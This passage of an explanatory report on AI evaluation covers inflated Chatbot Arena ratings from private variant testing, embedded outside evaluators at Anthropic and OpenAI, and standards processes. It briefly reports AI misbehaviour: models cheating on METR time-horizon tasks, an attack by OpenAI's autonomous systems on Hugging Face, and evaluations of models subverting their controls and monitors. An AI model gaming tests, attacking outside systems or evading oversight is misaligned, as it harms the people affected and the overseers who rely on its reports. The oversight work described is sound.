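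That is mildly reassuring, but the holdouts are too small to be conclusive. In the lower tiers, OpenAI had the solutions to 237 problems and lacked them for 53. The 10-point gap has a standard error of about 7.5 points, so its 95% interval runs from roughly −5 to +25 points. Access might have made no difference or added 20 points.

### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, shows users two answers from anonymous models and asks which is better. It turns the votes into ratings, much as chess federations do with game results. In April 2025, *The Leaderboard Illusion* reported that some companies had tested several private variants of a model on the site before a release, seen the ratings, and published only the one they preferred. Between January and March 2025, Meta tested 27 private variants ahead of Llama 4, and Google tested 10. The researchers found no private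 variants from academic laboratories. The researchers also had an interest of their own, since they ran experiments on the site with models from Cohere, which competes there.

Choosing the best of many ratings inflates the result even when the variants are equally good, just as choosing the best of many prompts does. If the errors in the ratings are independent and follow a normal distribution, then:

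expected excess = standard error × expected maximum of *n* standard normal draws

For 27 draws, the expected maximum is about 2.0. With a standard error of 10 points, the published rating will therefore be about 20 points too high on average:

| Equally good variants tested | Expected maximum | Average excess with a standard error of 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 points |
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 points |
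| 10 | 1.54 | 15 points |
| 27 | 2.00 | 20 points |
| 50 | 2.25 | 22 points |

Most of the benefit of testing several variants comes from the first few. A standard error of 10 points is realistic for a new model. Researchers submitted the same Cohere model twice under different labels, and it received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between the two copies. The margins of error were about 21 points, which corresponds to a standard error of nearly 11.

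Arena replied that the two ratings had overlapping intervals, so the difference was ordinary noise. That's true, but a company can exploit noise if it gets to pick the higher rating. Arena had a better case against the claim that private testing could add around 100 points. That figure came from a simulation, and Arena objected that the researchers had chosen the spread of the ratings arbitrarily. The study also reports the gain inconsistently, as about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another.

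Arena's own estimate was a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which fits a standard error of about 5 points in the formula above. The two sides therefore agree that the bias exists but disagree about its size. Arena also pointed out that the bias shrinks as new votes come in. The rating is therefore most misleading on launch day, when the most people are looking at it. If a model's first rating is 20 points too high, the excess falls to about 10 points once the site has collected as many new votes as it had originally, and to about 5 once it has collected three times as many.

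Arena also argued that testing variants helps companies find their best model, which benefits everyone. When the variants really differ, the winner is probably better than the average variant, although its rating will still be somewhat too high. Fresh votes won't help if a company has chosen the variant that best suits Arena's voters rather than the one most useful elsewhere.

The two sides also disagreed about fairness. *The Leaderboard Illusion* described the testing policy as undisclosed and available to a few preferred companies. Arena said it had published its rules in March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many variants as the site had room for. But it promised to state explicitly that multiple variants were allowed, which suggests the old rules hadn't made this clear.

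Private tests also brought companies data. Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the site's data, according to the study, while 83 open-weight models together received less than a third. The researchers found that training on such data could improve a model's results by up to 112%. Arena objected that this figure came from ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 questions scored by a model instead of human voters. The conference version of *The Leaderboard Illusion* names ArenaHard in its abstract, unlike the April version.

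Arena has changed its rules. Its policy as of April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, explicitly allows companies to test several variants before a release. If a model was tested anonymously, its rating stays marked as preliminary until enough people have voted on the public version. This rule is broader than Arena's first promise, which covered only companies that had tested more than ten variants in parallel, but the policy no longer specifies how many new votes are enough. A company that launches a model on Arena before its general release must confirm in writing that the two versions are identical. Arena also keeps a public list of retired models, after the study counted 205 that had quietly stopped appearing.

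Companies still receive the ratings of unreleased variants privately, and the policy doesn't require anyone to publish the number of these variants. A reader who sees a preliminary rating knows it may be too high, but can't work out by how much without that number.

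## Giving outside evaluators access and independence

A developer can follow a shared protocol exactly, report every setting and still give readers the wrong idea about its model. It chooses which version to test and whether to publish the result, and it has to make judgement calls that no protocol fully anticipates. For example, METR's time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol was about 11 hours or over 270 hours, depending on how METR counted cheating. A company testing its own model might prefer to show customers the longer figure and regulators the shorter one. Readers can't detect such choices from a report, so someone outside the company has to run the test, or at least check how the company ran it.

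### What each kind of claim requires

Outside evaluators can check a score on a public benchmark, or see how a product treats its users, with ordinary access through a company's app or paid interface and without the company's help. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists several studies of DeepSeek and Qwen models done with no company involvement.

To check a claim that a model can't do something dangerous, an evaluator needs a version without safeguards, and preferably the model's raw reasoning too. Companies have some experience providing special access. OpenAI has supported outside tests of early model versions since GPT-4, and the tests for GPT-5 covered subjects including offensive cybersecurity and deception.

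Some safety claims rest on evidence that no outsider could get by testing the model. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating AI research was low. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* says that Anthropic judged what the models could do mainly from a survey of 16 of its own staff. METR needed internal records to check the argument. It saw five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version of its report, read a draft of an internal review and got answers to more than two dozen questions. In its original review, METR (2026) said it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in the report.

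Other claims concern what happens inside the company, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model by its own staff. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that evaluators have to work inside the company to assess these claims. Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. By then, staff may have been using earlier versions for months, and a misaligned model could already have done damage. Apollo's example is an attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The problem arose much earlier in development, so testing the finished model couldn't have caught it. Apollo wants to be an embedded evaluator, so it has an interest in this argument, but the incident is good evidence for it.

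### The agreements of autumn 2026

After the attack, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI, promised outside evaluators "employee-like" access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had started work. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that METR publishes its own conclusions and that Anthropic can't veto them. Anthropic can still require METR to redact some sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

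OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November, with four evaluators. All four can publish, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. The details vary, and the fullest accounts are in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and the parties' statements quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

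| Evaluator | Scope | Publication | Redactions and delays |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, at Anthropic | Risk assessments by six staff with employee-like access | METR publishes, with no company veto | Anthropic can require redactions |
| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | Whether models try to subvert their alignment or controls; six staff for four months | Two public reports | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
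| METR, at OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far, with a test of its monitors planned | METR publishes | OpenAI's general terms |
| Transluce, at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment evaluations; six weeks from early December | Transluce publishes, but only results on released models | OpenAI sees the report first and can request redactions of non-public information |
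| Goodfire, at OpenAI | Analysis of models' internal workings to monitor and debug training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some public findings | OpenAI's general terms |

METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, though companies have given it access and free tokens. Transluce and its staff aren't taking payment for the pilot either, but OpenAI covers their computing costs and provides devices and a temporary workspace. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role seems a lot like contract work.

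Transluce's staff will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but they can't publish what they find about it. This restriction is serious because risks during internal use were a large part of the case for putting evaluators inside companies, and the public will learn nothing directly about those risks from this pilot. The full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

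Apollo can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. However, an employee's warning about something that left no written record could still stay private.

### The AI Evaluator Forum's conditions

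On 18 September, before either company announced its arrangements, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which sets out five conditions. Signatories included the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and, in a personal capacity, staff of METR and Transluce.

The signatories want evaluators to be independent, which means a frontier company shouldn't own or govern them, do other significant business with them, or make their payment depend on what they find. METR refuses payment, which helps it meet this standard. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it still isn't independent, and quotes METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. METR also works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those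 employees. An accountant with comparable ties to a client might have to withdraw from an audit. These ties are a fair objection to treating METR as that kind of auditor, but they don't show that it has softened any findings, and its review of Anthropic's February report is some evidence that it hasn't. Goodfire is a harder case. Mowshowitz cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying the company for over $5 billion, and that Goodfire turned it down.

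The letter also asks companies to embed several organisations with different expertise, and to let them explain where they disagree. OpenAI has four embedded evaluators, more than Anthropic, but all of them work on alignment, safeguards or monitoring, and mostly on separate questions, so two of them are unlikely to give conflicting answers to the same question. Anthropic also works with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. Both have less access and more limited publishing rights than METR.

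On transparency, the signatories accept redactions that protect intellectual property, privacy, customers' information, security or public safety, provided the redaction process has a time limit. Anthropic had wider rights in its latest METR assessment, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could publish its highest-level conclusions, disclose the redactions and list important evidence that it couldn't discuss. That is much better than silent editing, but readers have to take a good deal on trust. OpenAI can also redact any non-public information from Transluce's report. Its pilot does better on direct communication with the board, which is also part of the transparency condition, because Transluce can take concerns to the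 Safety and Security Committee.

Evaluators also need protection from retaliation, including hostile lawsuits and the loss of funding after an unflattering report. An evaluator that takes no money from a company has less to lose, but the company can still end its access. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Gyges objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it, whereas a bank can't remove its regulator. The OpenAI pilots have the same problem. Transluce and OpenAI intend to do a more complete assessment in early 2027, but they haven't settled the details, so Transluce has a reason to stay on good terms with the company. Transluce's right to escalate disputes helps, but OpenAI still decides whether to grant requests for more access.

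The last condition is access equivalent to that of a company's own highly privileged employees, including private conversations with relevant staff. Anthropic's arrangement comes closest, though Transluce says its own access is not comparable to an employee's. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, points out that none of OpenAI's assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. Apollo can speak freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others, that no standards for such work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz is glad that OpenAI voluntarily chose credible partners, but he concludes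 that the programme doesn't meet Altman's promise, which is correct on the published terms.

### The developers' case for limits

Developers have good reasons to restrict some access. Evaluators are attractive targets for hackers, and METR (2026) disclosed two incidents. In March 2026, attackers stole a key that let them run public models at METR's expense. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an entry point METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information, but it regarded both incidents as near misses and spent more on security afterwards.

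Evaluators reply that they can manage this risk. METR (2026) sorts its information into six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. Embedding evaluators in a company should also help, since they have less need to copy its secrets elsewhere when they work on its devices. Security is therefore a better reason to control where evaluators work than to limit what they can see.

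Trade secrets are a stronger reason to limit publication. Anthropic says that some safety-relevant information, such as details of computing and training, is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors. It said its redactions to METR's October assessment targeted information that could speed up other AI developers. Someone worried about the pace of AI progress might want those redactions too. But the company that benefits from secrecy also decides what counts as secret, and it could use a broad right to redact to hide embarrassing facts. Apollo's answer is what it calls "meta-transparency", the right to explain publicly how the restrictions affected its work.

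How much a company needs to hide probably depends on the subject. In a pilot in February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* says that, apart from cases it flags, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. The pilot examined the risk of misaligned agents inside the companies. The October assessment, which lost most of its best evidence, examined how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research, and information about that would be more useful to rivals.

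According to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish them. A delay makes sense when a report describes a way around a safeguard that attackers could still use. It's harder to justify for a finding that a company ignored its own safety policy, because publishing that wouldn't help an attacker. A fixed deadline would stop a company from using an unfinished repair to postpone a report indefinitely.

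Outside evaluations also take up staff time. Anthropic staff had to answer METR's two dozen questions about one section of a risk report, and engineers who explain a training run to visitors have less time to work on the next one. Embedded evaluators with broad access to internal documents can look up many answers themselves. Restricting them to a few approved employees and records may save less time than it seems to, because they then have to ask for everything else.

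### From access to evidence and action

Even generous terms don't guarantee a useful result. The American think tank Brookings makes this point in the title of *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026), where it asks how to ensure that evaluators' results are useful once companies have let them in. METR's October assessment had this problem. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and both METR and Anthropic's researchers were unsure what to make of it. More access wouldn't necessarily have resolved the uncertainty. An evaluator also needs a precise claim to test, a method chosen before seeing the records, and some idea of which results would count against the company. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, similarly said that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, EconoTimes reported.

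Even a sound finding may not lead a company to change anything. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center in November 2026, looked for public evidence that companies act on outside evaluations. Casper, Singh and two colleagues collected 449 reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations, published between March 2023 and August 2026, and extracted 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models. They classified 211 of these as adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might indicate a credible safety hazard under the developers' own safety frameworks.

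Of these, 179 met the study's criteria for significant risk. For 154 of them, or 86%, the researchers found no specific and proportionate public response from the company. A response counted only if the company documented a particular measure, such as a new safeguard or a change to the model, and explicitly attributed it to the finding. Policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case involved binding action.

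The 86% may include findings that companies acted on, because a company that fixed a problem quietly, or announced the fix without crediting the evaluator, would count as having made no response. If companies had quietly dealt with half of the 154 findings, the share without a response would fall to 43%. We can't determine from the study how often this happened, and the Belfer Center claims only that there is limited public evidence of consistent responses. Casper also signed the AI Evaluator Forum's letter, so he isn't neutral about outside oversight.

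Still, if companies did fix these problems, they could easily have said so, and evaluators need to see a fix to test whether it works. Casper and his colleagues compare AI evaluators with oversight bodies in food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and recommend formal ways for companies to respond to findings and for others to verify the fixes. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee will soon have Transluce's unredacted findings. The committee could publish what the company did about each one, leaving out only the details that would help an attacker.

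## How experts, governments and standards bodies reach agreement

The cybersecurity agency could now write a sound protocol for its exploit test. An institute in another country could write an equally sound one with a larger token budget and a stricter rule on cheating, and the two would get different scores for the same model. For the scores to be comparable, both would have to follow the same rules. Researchers, governments, standards bodies and companies are all trying to get testers to agree on such rules, using procedures that differ in who gets a say and how detailed the resulting agreement is.

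### Surveying experts

In February 2026, a new initiative called Evals-Consensus set out to learn which evaluation practices experts agree on. According to AI Evaluation Digest's *2026 February "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026), people could nominate themselves on its website, and the organisers wanted participants from policy, academia, industry and evaluation practice. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions separately, see a summary of everyone's answers and then answer again. Answering separately reduces the influence of senior or talkative participants, and the second round lets people change their minds.

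In the study, 121 participants in four groups considered 32 practices over two rounds and reached consensus on 27. The organisers preregistered the study by recording the procedure before they collected answers. This makes it much harder to lower the consensus threshold afterwards to include a practice they favour.

The thresholds were 50% and 70%. These look low for a Delphi study but may not be easier to reach, because studies can count support differently. *Guidance List for repOrting Bibliometric AnaLyses (GLOBAL)* (2026), which used the method to write reporting rules for studies of scientific publications, required 80% and gives 75% as the common figure. It counted any rating from 7 to 9 on a nine-point scale as support. A 70% threshold that counted only the highest rating could be harder to reach than its 80% threshold.

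With 121 participants, a result of 70% has a margin of error of about 8 points, so a practice that narrowly passed might have failed with a different 121 people. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), another Delphi study, had 272 experts, and even with that many the margin would be more than 5 points. These margins assume a random sample, but people who volunteer for a project on better evaluation probably support it more than most of their colleagues do, so the survey may overstate support in the field as a whole.

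An overall percentage can also hide a split between groups. Suppose four groups of 30 people vote on a practice, and support is 90% in each of three groups but only 20% in the fourth. Overall support is 72.5%, enough to pass a 70% threshold even though most of one group objects. Splits are also hard to measure when groups are small. With 30 people in each, two groups would have to differ by about 25 percentage points before chance became an unlikely explanation.

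The candidate practices probably came from a literature review by Reuel and colleagues, who built the reporting tool Evaluation Cards. They planned to use the review's results in a later Delphi study, and one of them lists Evals Consensus as an affiliation. They screened 748 papers, kept 52 and extracted 730 recommendations. One covers whether the developer published a verifiable preregistration. Another is that evaluators should describe how they checked for contamination and whether the checks will still work on future models.

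The reviewers kept recommendations likely to provoke disagreement about values, but excluded those that applied only to one type of evaluation, such as medical tests. The exclusion makes consensus easier to reach, because most experts can accept that an evaluator should describe its contamination checks, but fewer would agree on how many test items to keep secret so that the checks work.

Nobody can tell from the total of 27 which groups opposed the other five practices, or why. People probably disagree partly because they have different jobs. Reuel and colleagues interviewed 12 evaluators, engineers and policy specialists about which information was essential for their work and which was merely useful, and the answers varied by role. The practices also burden some groups more than others. For example, a developer that preregisters a test gives up some freedom to change it, while a regulator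 gets a more trustworthy result and gives up nothing.

Evals-Consensus published its guidance by June, about four months after the project launched, following a public consultation. The *2026 June "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026) reports that the guidance covers how to construct, document, maintain and use evaluations, and how to report the results. Individuals and organisations from around the world signed an accompanying statement of support. The guidance is not binding, however, and signing a statement is much easier than changing a testing programme. The signatures would be more informative if each organisation listed the practices it already follows.

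Expert agreement also isn't evidence that a practice makes scores more comparable. Two laboratories could check this by testing the same model before and after adopting the practice and seeing whether their scores move closer together.

### Government institutes

According to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), CAISI founded the Network in November 2024. Its members are governments: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. It was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until December 2025, when it took its present name and focused on the science of evaluation.

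That month, CAISI hosted the members in San Diego alongside NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. Researchers and companies joined the discussions, and in February 2026 the Network published what its members agreed on. As UK AISI summarises the eight areas of consensus, evaluators should:

- decide what an evaluation is for before developing or running it
- explain their methods so that others can, in principle, repeat the test
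- aim for either a model's best performance or its performance in expected use, depending on the objective
- check the quality of the design and the results, for example by reading transcripts
- describe each evaluation separately in the report
- make the main findings understandable to non-specialists
- strengthen validity, for instance with uncertainty estimates and realistic test conditions
- consider different languages and cultures

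Two institutes could follow all eight and still get scores that nobody can compare, for example if they had the same objective but chose different token budgets. The Network's members have been more precise before. In their third joint exercise, three institutes agreed on common settings for the cyber tests, but these were a baseline for one exercise, and the consensus statement doesn't make them a general rule.

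The Network doesn't force a decision where its members disagree. It published five open questions alongside the areas of consensus:

- whether evaluators should use risk models, which are theories of how the thing they measure could lead to real harm
- what to prioritise when money, staff and time are short
- which information to share and which to withhold
- how flexible report templates should be
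- how to test whole AI systems rather than only the models inside them

Publishing a list like this is more honest than hiding disagreement behind vague wording, but it doesn't give members a way to settle the questions. By July, individual institutes had written posts on three of them, which UK AISI lists in its account of the Network's next meeting. The Canadian institute wrote about disclosure. France's INESIA recommended that evaluators with limited resources first identify the decision their work will inform and which results would change it. They can then start with light testing and go deeper only if they find something.

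Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) starts from the fact that people use models inside products, which add tools, filters and searches of stored documents. Testers therefore need a realistic copy of the product's environment, and they need to measure how the system reached a result as well as whether the result was right. For example, a hospital that buys a chatbot would learn little from the underlying model's score if the errors come from the document search.

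These posts are useful, but each gives a single institute's view. UK AISI's list includes no posts on risk models or report templates. Templates may be more urgent, because without an agreed minimum for what reports must include, the institutes can keep leaving out details that others need to compare results.

In July 2026, the Network met in Seoul and completed its first guidance document. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) describes the intended readers as third-party evaluators and organisations that assess models for governments and businesses. It explains how to choose a benchmark, set the test conditions, elicit a model's abilities, and run and debug the test. Companies attended both meetings, and civil society groups also attended the one in Seoul. UK AISI's accounts mention no public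 draft, so an evaluator without an invitation may have had no chance to object before the text was final.

The guidance covers automated tests that already exist, because new third-party evaluators are likely to start with these. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science leaves out:

- how to build a new evaluation or interpret the results
- tests of agents
- propensity tests
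- safeguard tests and red teaming
- human uplift studies
- assessments that need an expert to judge whether the model works at a professional level
- open-world evaluations, an emerging type of test

Starting with the simplest kind of test was reasonable, but the excluded kinds produce most of the results that governments argue about. ARC-AGI-3, METR's time horizons and UK AISI's simulated network attacks all test agents. OpenAI's test of whether a model oversteps its authorised target measures a propensity. The Network refers readers to NIST AI 800-2, METR's example protocol and two research papers for agents, and to a paper from the research organisation RAND for uplift studies. Evaluators can follow any of these, but those who choose different ones will be no closer to a common protocol. The Network plans to work on agents next.

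The guidance came about 20 months after the Network was founded and seven months after the San Diego meeting. Members don't have to follow it, but they have a practical reason to, since they test models together and would otherwise have to agree on the same basic points each time.

### NIST AI 800-2

The Network's guidance builds on NIST AI 800-2, which came out of a more open process. NIST, an American agency, writes a draft, publishes it for comment by anyone, including companies and people in other countries, and then decides what to change. Commenters have no vote, so a company and a graduate student formally have the same standing, although the company has the resources to send a much longer response.

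Reuel and colleagues date the initial public draft to January 2026. NIST described it in mid-February as recently released for comment, and the Network's guidance still linked to it in July. This suggests that NIST had not yet published a final version and that the Network based its guidance on a text that could still change. The two documents already differ in terminology, with the Network using "capability elicitation" for what NIST's draft calls "performance optimisation". If NIST's final version differs from the Network's guidance in substance, evaluators will have to choose between two voluntary documents, neither of which overrides the other.

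The two documents also share an origin, since NIST says the Network's preliminary consensus reflects many of CAISI's own efforts, including the draft. This overlap makes it easier to follow both, but their agreement isn't independent evidence that a practice works. The shared origin also gives the United States considerable influence over the consensus. NIST describes CAISI's aims in the Network as promoting innovation, reflecting American values and countering authoritarian influence. Those aims could affect which abilities the members decide to test, though they have little effect on technical matters such as the formula for a standard error.

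### Formal standards

The International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission jointly run the international committee for AI standards, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42. Its members are national standards bodies, such as the British Standards Institution, which send experts from companies, universities and government. A company therefore can't vote in its own name, but its staff can help write the text and shape their country's position. OpenAI says it takes part in the committee's work.

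A standard begins as a proposal that the national bodies must approve. A working group of experts then writes a draft, and the committee discusses objections until it reaches consensus. ISO defines consensus as general agreement without sustained opposition on important issues from any important party, so it doesn't require unanimity. Early drafts usually circulate only within the committee. Later the text goes to all the national bodies for an enquiry vote, and many of them invite public comments before voting.

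At this stage, a draft passes if at least two-thirds of the committee's participating members vote for it and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. Abstentions don't count. The second condition can be stricter than the first. If only 30 members vote, all of them participating members, and they split 20 to 10 in favour, the draft meets the two-thirds requirement but fails because a third of the votes are against it. It would need 23 votes to pass, or about 77%. Each national body has one vote whatever the size of its country's AI industry, so the result shows agreement between countries rather than between experts.

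The whole process usually takes about three years. By Todd's figures, the best score on FrontierMath more than doubled in about nine months, to near the maximum, so a standard that named a particular benchmark would probably be out of date when it was published. It would be more useful for the standard to fix the parts of an evaluation that change slowly, such as how to calculate uncertainty, how to keep items used for tuning separate from those used for reported scores, and what to disclose. The committee could leave the choice of benchmarks to a separate list updated every few months.

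The committee's best-known AI standard, ISO/IEC 42001 from 2023, sets requirements for how an organisation manages its AI work. An assessor can certify a company against it, but two certified companies could still test their models under different conditions, because the standard covers management rather than model scores.

Europe has its own standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, whose joint AI committee is preparing standards to support the European Union's AI Act. National bodies vote on these as well. The standards are voluntary, but once the European Commission cites one in the EU's official journal, a company that follows it is presumed to comply with the parts of the law it covers. An ISO standard does not have this effect by itself. A company can use another method, but it then has to show that the method is good enough.

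In 2023, the Commission originally requested standards on high-risk systems, such as AI used in hiring, rather than on general-purpose models. The committee missed the first deadline, in April 2025. Companies that train frontier models couldn't wait for a formal standard, because their duties under the Act began that August.

### The EU Code of Practice

The European Union filled the gap with its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. The Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting, and about a thousand people from companies, universities, civil society and governments took part. The experts published three drafts, collected comments on each, and decided what to put in the next one. The process began in September 2024, and the Commission published the final version a little over nine months later, on 10 July 2025. This was much faster than developing a formal standard,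 mainly because the drafters didn't need a qualified majority of national bodies to approve each version.

A company can choose whether to sign the Code, but the AI Act applies either way. Until a harmonised European standard exists, signing gives a company an accepted way to show that it complies with the Act. This makes the Code much harder to ignore than the Network's guidance.

Its chapter on safety and security requires model evaluations to have three properties, as the Network notes in its own guidance. Internal validity means that the result is correct under the conditions of the test. Singapore's first GSM8K score lacked it because the software misread some of the model's answers. External validity means that the result also holds in real-world conditions. An exploit benchmark of old, well-known flaws might lack it even if every score is correct. Reproducibility means that somebody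 else can repeat the evaluation and get the same result.

These are the right properties to ask for, but companies can disagree about how to demonstrate them. One company might repeat its own test and call the result reproducible, while another might set a tolerance in advance and ask an outside laboratory to repeat the test, which would be much stronger evidence. The requirements can also conflict. A realistic test on a company's live network has better external validity than a simulation, but nobody else may be able to repeat it.

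Regulators also have to decide how much rigour to demand, since a perfect evaluation could take longer than developing the next model. Experts from the EU's AI Office and other institutions proposed a method in a *Science* article that AI Evaluation Digest summarised in February. A regulator would first ask whether an evaluation suits its purpose and is necessary, and only then weigh its burden against its effectiveness. The order matters because a test that doesn't measure the right thing wastes money, even if it is cheap.

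In June 2026, AI Evaluation Digest reported that the Commission had appointed a scientific panel of independent experts, whose tasks include methods for assessing risk. The panel could help make the Code's general requirements more precise. In a 2025 paper that Reuel and colleagues cite, RAND researchers proposed another option, a European task force on evaluation standards for general-purpose models.

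Countries could use the same tests without all adopting a law like Europe's. *A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, on the OECD's AI policy site, argues that governments can standardise evaluations even if some make them mandatory and others leave them voluntary. A company could then run one test and submit the result in several places, which would cut costs and help smaller companies enter markets. This is probably the most realistic kind of international agreement, because governments would have to accept each other's measurements but not each other's rules about which models to allow.

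### Industry and mixed bodies

Companies can agree among themselves more quickly, since they already run the tests and know where the tests go wrong. The Frontier Model Forum, whose founders include OpenAI, writes up common industry practice. Its *Issue Brief* on early best practices for safety evaluations describes the measurement science as still relatively immature. The Forum says its later report on capability assessments is a snapshot of the field and doesn't describe any one organisation's methods.

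That approach lets companies discuss their practices without revealing who does what, but it also prevents outsiders from using the report to check whether a particular company follows a practice or whether any company objected to it. A description of what companies already do is also a weak basis for a standard if every member makes the same mistake, such as tuning its prompts on the test items it later reports scores on.

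OpenAI helped to found the Appia Foundation, which is hosted by the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports shared software projects. Appia has the more ambitious aim of turning international standards and other established frameworks into practical criteria for assessing models, infrastructure and applications. For instance, if a standard requires a company to test its model for dangerous abilities, an Appia specification could list the evidence an assessor should ask to see. The assessor could be a third party, and other organisations could reuse its findings instead of repeating the assessment.

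The reuse could save a lot of work, because different companies often build the model, the data centre and the final product. Without it, a hospital that buys an AI product might have to ask for evidence about all three. But Appia can't fully make up for gaps in the standards it translates. If neither the standard nor Appia's specification fixes a token budget, an assessor can confirm that two companies complied even though their scores aren't comparable.

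Appia describes its specifications as open, but OpenAI's announcement doesn't explain who will approve them or how members will settle disagreements. These details will determine how far outsiders should trust the result. OpenAI also takes part in the ISO/IEC committee, NIST's AI consortium and the Frontier Model Forum. This helps keep their documents consistent, but it also lets a large company argue for the same position in every group, while a small evaluator may have to pick one.

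Evaluators have written their own standard, the AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1, which sets minimum operating conditions for independent third-party evaluations. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) lists the Forum's founding members, which include METR, Transluce, RAND, SecureBio and a research group at Princeton University, and notes that the European AI Office has endorsed key provisions of the standard. The endorsement gives a private document some official weight without a formal vote. AEF-1 covers the conditions under which evaluators work, so it complements a test protocol. The evaluators who wrote it would benefit from better access to models, just as companies benefit from rules that limit access.

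A group that concentrates on one subject can probably agree on more detail than a committee that has to cover every use of AI. NTI's *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice* (2026) describes one such group, which develops ways to compare biological evaluations between organisations and countries. It separates what an evaluator tested from the conclusions the result can support. An evaluator might test a model alone, a complete system, a set of safeguards, or how much better people perform with AI. Answering hard questions about viruses doesn't necessarily show that a model can help a novice in a laboratory, so a score from one kind of test shouldn't stand in for another.

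Governments are also getting involved in how companies develop models. On 12 October 2026, UK AISI published *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, its view of the emerging challenges facing frontier AI organisations. The institute has tested these companies' models and can draw on what went wrong. But this is one government body's view, and the document would need support from companies and other institutes before it could serve as a shared standard.

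The procedures also influence one another. NIST's draft shaped the Network's guidance, and Appia wants to build on formal standards. A detailed practice could therefore start in a small expert group, be tested jointly by institutes, and become a formal standard once it has proved useful. The table compares the main procedures.

| Procedure | Who takes part | Public drafts | How disagreement is settled | Time | Binding? |
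|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evals-Consensus | 121 experts in four groups | Public consultation | Thresholds of 50% and 70%, over two rounds | About 4 months | No |
| The Network | Ten government members, with outsiders at meetings | None mentioned by UK AISI | Left as open questions | 20 months from founding to first guidance | No |
| NIST AI 800-2 | NIST writes, anyone can comment | Yes | NIST decides | Apparently still a draft in July 2026, after 6 months | No |
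| ISO/IEC standards | National bodies and their experts | Usually only at the enquiry stage | Discussion, then a vote | Usually about 3 years | Only if a law or contract requires it |
| European standards | National bodies and their experts | At the enquiry stage | Discussion, then a vote | First AI Act deadline missed | No, but following a cited standard gives a presumption of compliance |
| EU Code of Practice | Independent experts and about 1,000 participants | Three | The drafting experts decide | A little over 9 months | Voluntary to sign, but the AI Act applies anyway |
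| Frontier Model Forum | Member companies | Finished reports | Reports describe general practice | No fixed schedule | No |
| Appia Foundation | OpenAI and other founders | Plans open specifications | Not explained in OpenAI's announcement | Specifications still to come | Only if a law or contract requires it |

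## Obstacles to agreement between countries

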